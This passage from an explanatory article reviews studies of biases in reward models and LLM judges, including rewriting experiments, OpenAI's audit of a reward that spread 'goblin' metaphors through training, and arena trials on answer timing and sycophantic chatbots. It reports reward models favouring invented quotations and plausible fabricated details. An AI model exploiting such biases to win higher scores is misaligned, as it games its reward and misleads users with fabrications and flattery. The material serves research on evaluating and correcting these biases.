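
Several of these biases look like versions of one preference for detail, so the count overstates the number of distinct ones. The search also found less familiar candidates, such as a preference for novelty and for answers that match the source text word for word. When the researchers started the search from five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, it found almost no new social biases. They take this as a sign that such biases have little effect on these judges, but the teacher may also be poor at recognising them.

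The standard for keeping a bias is low, because any increase in errors is enough. Moral licensing passed with an increase of 0.4 points, or two or three pairs out of 620. The teacher is also much larger than the judges and rewrites only the wrong answer, so any general improvement in the writing counts as evidence of the bias. The test has no comparison in which the teacher paraphrases the wrong answers without adding a bias, which would show how much of the 6.9 points comes from rewriting alone.

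The researchers checked two other explanations. The first was that rewriting had corrected wrong answers, but this rarely happened, and the share of pairs whose answers agreed rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The second, length, is harder to rule out. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was only 27.9% after the researchers cut them to their original length. For a Mistral judge, the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. The researchers treat the remaining increase as proof that length isn't the whole explanation. But most of the increase disappeared, and since cutting off an answer also makes it worse, the test can't show how much of the original increase was due to length.

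The biases carried over to stronger judges. The researchers rewrote JudgeBench's wrong answers with ten biases from the smallest judge, kept only the pairs that another model misjudged in both orders, and checked them by hand. The resulting test, JudgeBench-Pro, has 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o got 74.7% of them wrong, compared with 36.7% on the original test, and the average error rate of five strong models rose by 25.9 points. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary judging because the researchers selected pairs that a model had already failed.

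### Stricter searches

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for traits that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favors but a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors. A language model proposes traits after reading answers and their scores, then suggests variations on the most promising ones. To test a trait, a rewriting model produces one version of an answer with the trait and one without it, so both versions have been rewritten. The final tests use rewriting models from three companies because these are less likely to introduce the same unintended changes.

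Seventeen candidate biases reached the last test, which used new prompts, and 10 of them held up for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led the proposing model to suggest spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an invented quotation from an official. A follow-up test showed that it favoured plausible invented details in general. Claude preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

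The size of an effect can also depend on the request. Turning an answer into a list changed the reward model's score by only 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts, but added 2.30 for how-to questions. Even a strong effect may be irrelevant to a ranking. For example, no chatbot puts three spaces between its words, so a bias involving that spacing can't favour one chatbot over another.

These searches depend on testing because plausible explanations often fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o which traits had led a reward model to score one answer above another. They then added each trait to the lower-scored answer and removed it from the higher-scored one. Both scores changed in the expected direction for only 35–38% of the explanations. An explainer trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. A failed test doesn't always mean the explanation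 was wrong, because a clumsy rewrite can hide a real effect.

### OpenAI's goblin audit

Developers sometimes have to trace a bias after it has reached the public. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the mentions became much more noticeable after GPT-5.4.

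OpenAI then divided ChatGPT's responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This showed where the problem was concentrated but not what caused it, because the instructions for that personality asked for playful language and might alone have produced some of the extra mentions.

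To find out whether training had encouraged the habit, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, a reward originally designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

This comparison is an example of matching, because OpenAI compared existing outputs instead of altering them. Matching by task removes one important confounder, since some tasks may lead to both goblins and high scores. But an output with a goblin may also contain more jokes and livelier metaphors, which may have raised its reward. An intervention would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same output and score it again. The 76.2% figure also gives only the share of datasets that showed an increase, not the size of the increase.

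OpenAI has other evidence for its explanation. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, which suggests that the habit had spread. Some of the models' outputs had become training data for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex. Because OpenAI made several changes, a later decline in goblin mentions wouldn't prove that the reward had caused them.

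### What each method can show, and its cost

| Method | What stays the same | What can still mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing votes | Only the traits in the regression | Any unmeasured trait | Almost nothing once the votes exist |
| Matching outputs by task | The task | Other differences between the outputs | Several outputs for each task |
| Rewriting once | Whatever the rewriter leaves alone | The rewriter's habits | One rewrite per answer |
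| Rewriting twice | The rewriter's habits as well | Traits that change along with the target | Two rewrites per answer |

Observation and matching are still useful because they show which traits occur in practice and where. OpenAI could not have tested the word "goblin" before someone noticed it. Rewriting is better for establishing a cause, and it is cheap when the judge is a program. In 2024, Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

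Human verdicts cost far more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per verdict, or about $300 for the 100 pairs on a single trait. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect the gap on length but too large to detect the small effects that can reorder a leaderboard.

### Randomised trials with voters

An arena can run much larger experiments because its voters are already there. The French site Compar:IA ran one by accident, and *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses the results. To save money, the site began reusing some stored answers in March 2026. When a model had already answered a visitor's opening prompt, a random draw decided whether the visitor got a stored answer or a new one. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually, like new ones, but a software fault made them appear in a median of 0.3 seconds, compared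 with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

Showing an answer all at once instead of gradually cut its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, based on 1,005 non-tied votes. Chen and colleagues also compared 265 texts that had received non-tied votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. This second comparison isn't randomised, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation. Voters were also less likely to call the instant answers complete and more likely to call them superficial or incorrect. As with Wu's swapped answers, people gave reasons about content when something else had influenced their choices.

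Instant answers may be penalized partly because they contrast with an answer still being written beside them. They also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers appeared at once, but the drop was about half as large. The prompts were unusual, since the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the draw, and many were short factual questions. But the penalty was larger for long answers, so it might be at least as large on an arena with more demanding prompts.

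Scale AI found that users of SEAL Showdown preferred slower answers. In this study, however, answers that appeared gradually did not win noticeably more often when congestion delayed them. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. Slow answers on SEAL Showdown may therefore have won for other reasons, such as better reasoning, although the two sites have different users and designs.

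The Compar:IA trial tests how an answer appears, not how it is written. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment on tone. In it, 500 adults discussed a personal problem with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, which were randomly labelled A, B and C, and then chose between them. This design suits whole conversations, but it can't separate tone from content because the three chatbots also give different advice.

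The formatting experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues called for would avoid this problem. An arena could remove the formatting, except for code and tables, from one randomly chosen answer in each battle. About 2,400 votes would be enough to measure the effect to within two percentage points, which is a tiny fraction of the votes Arena already has.
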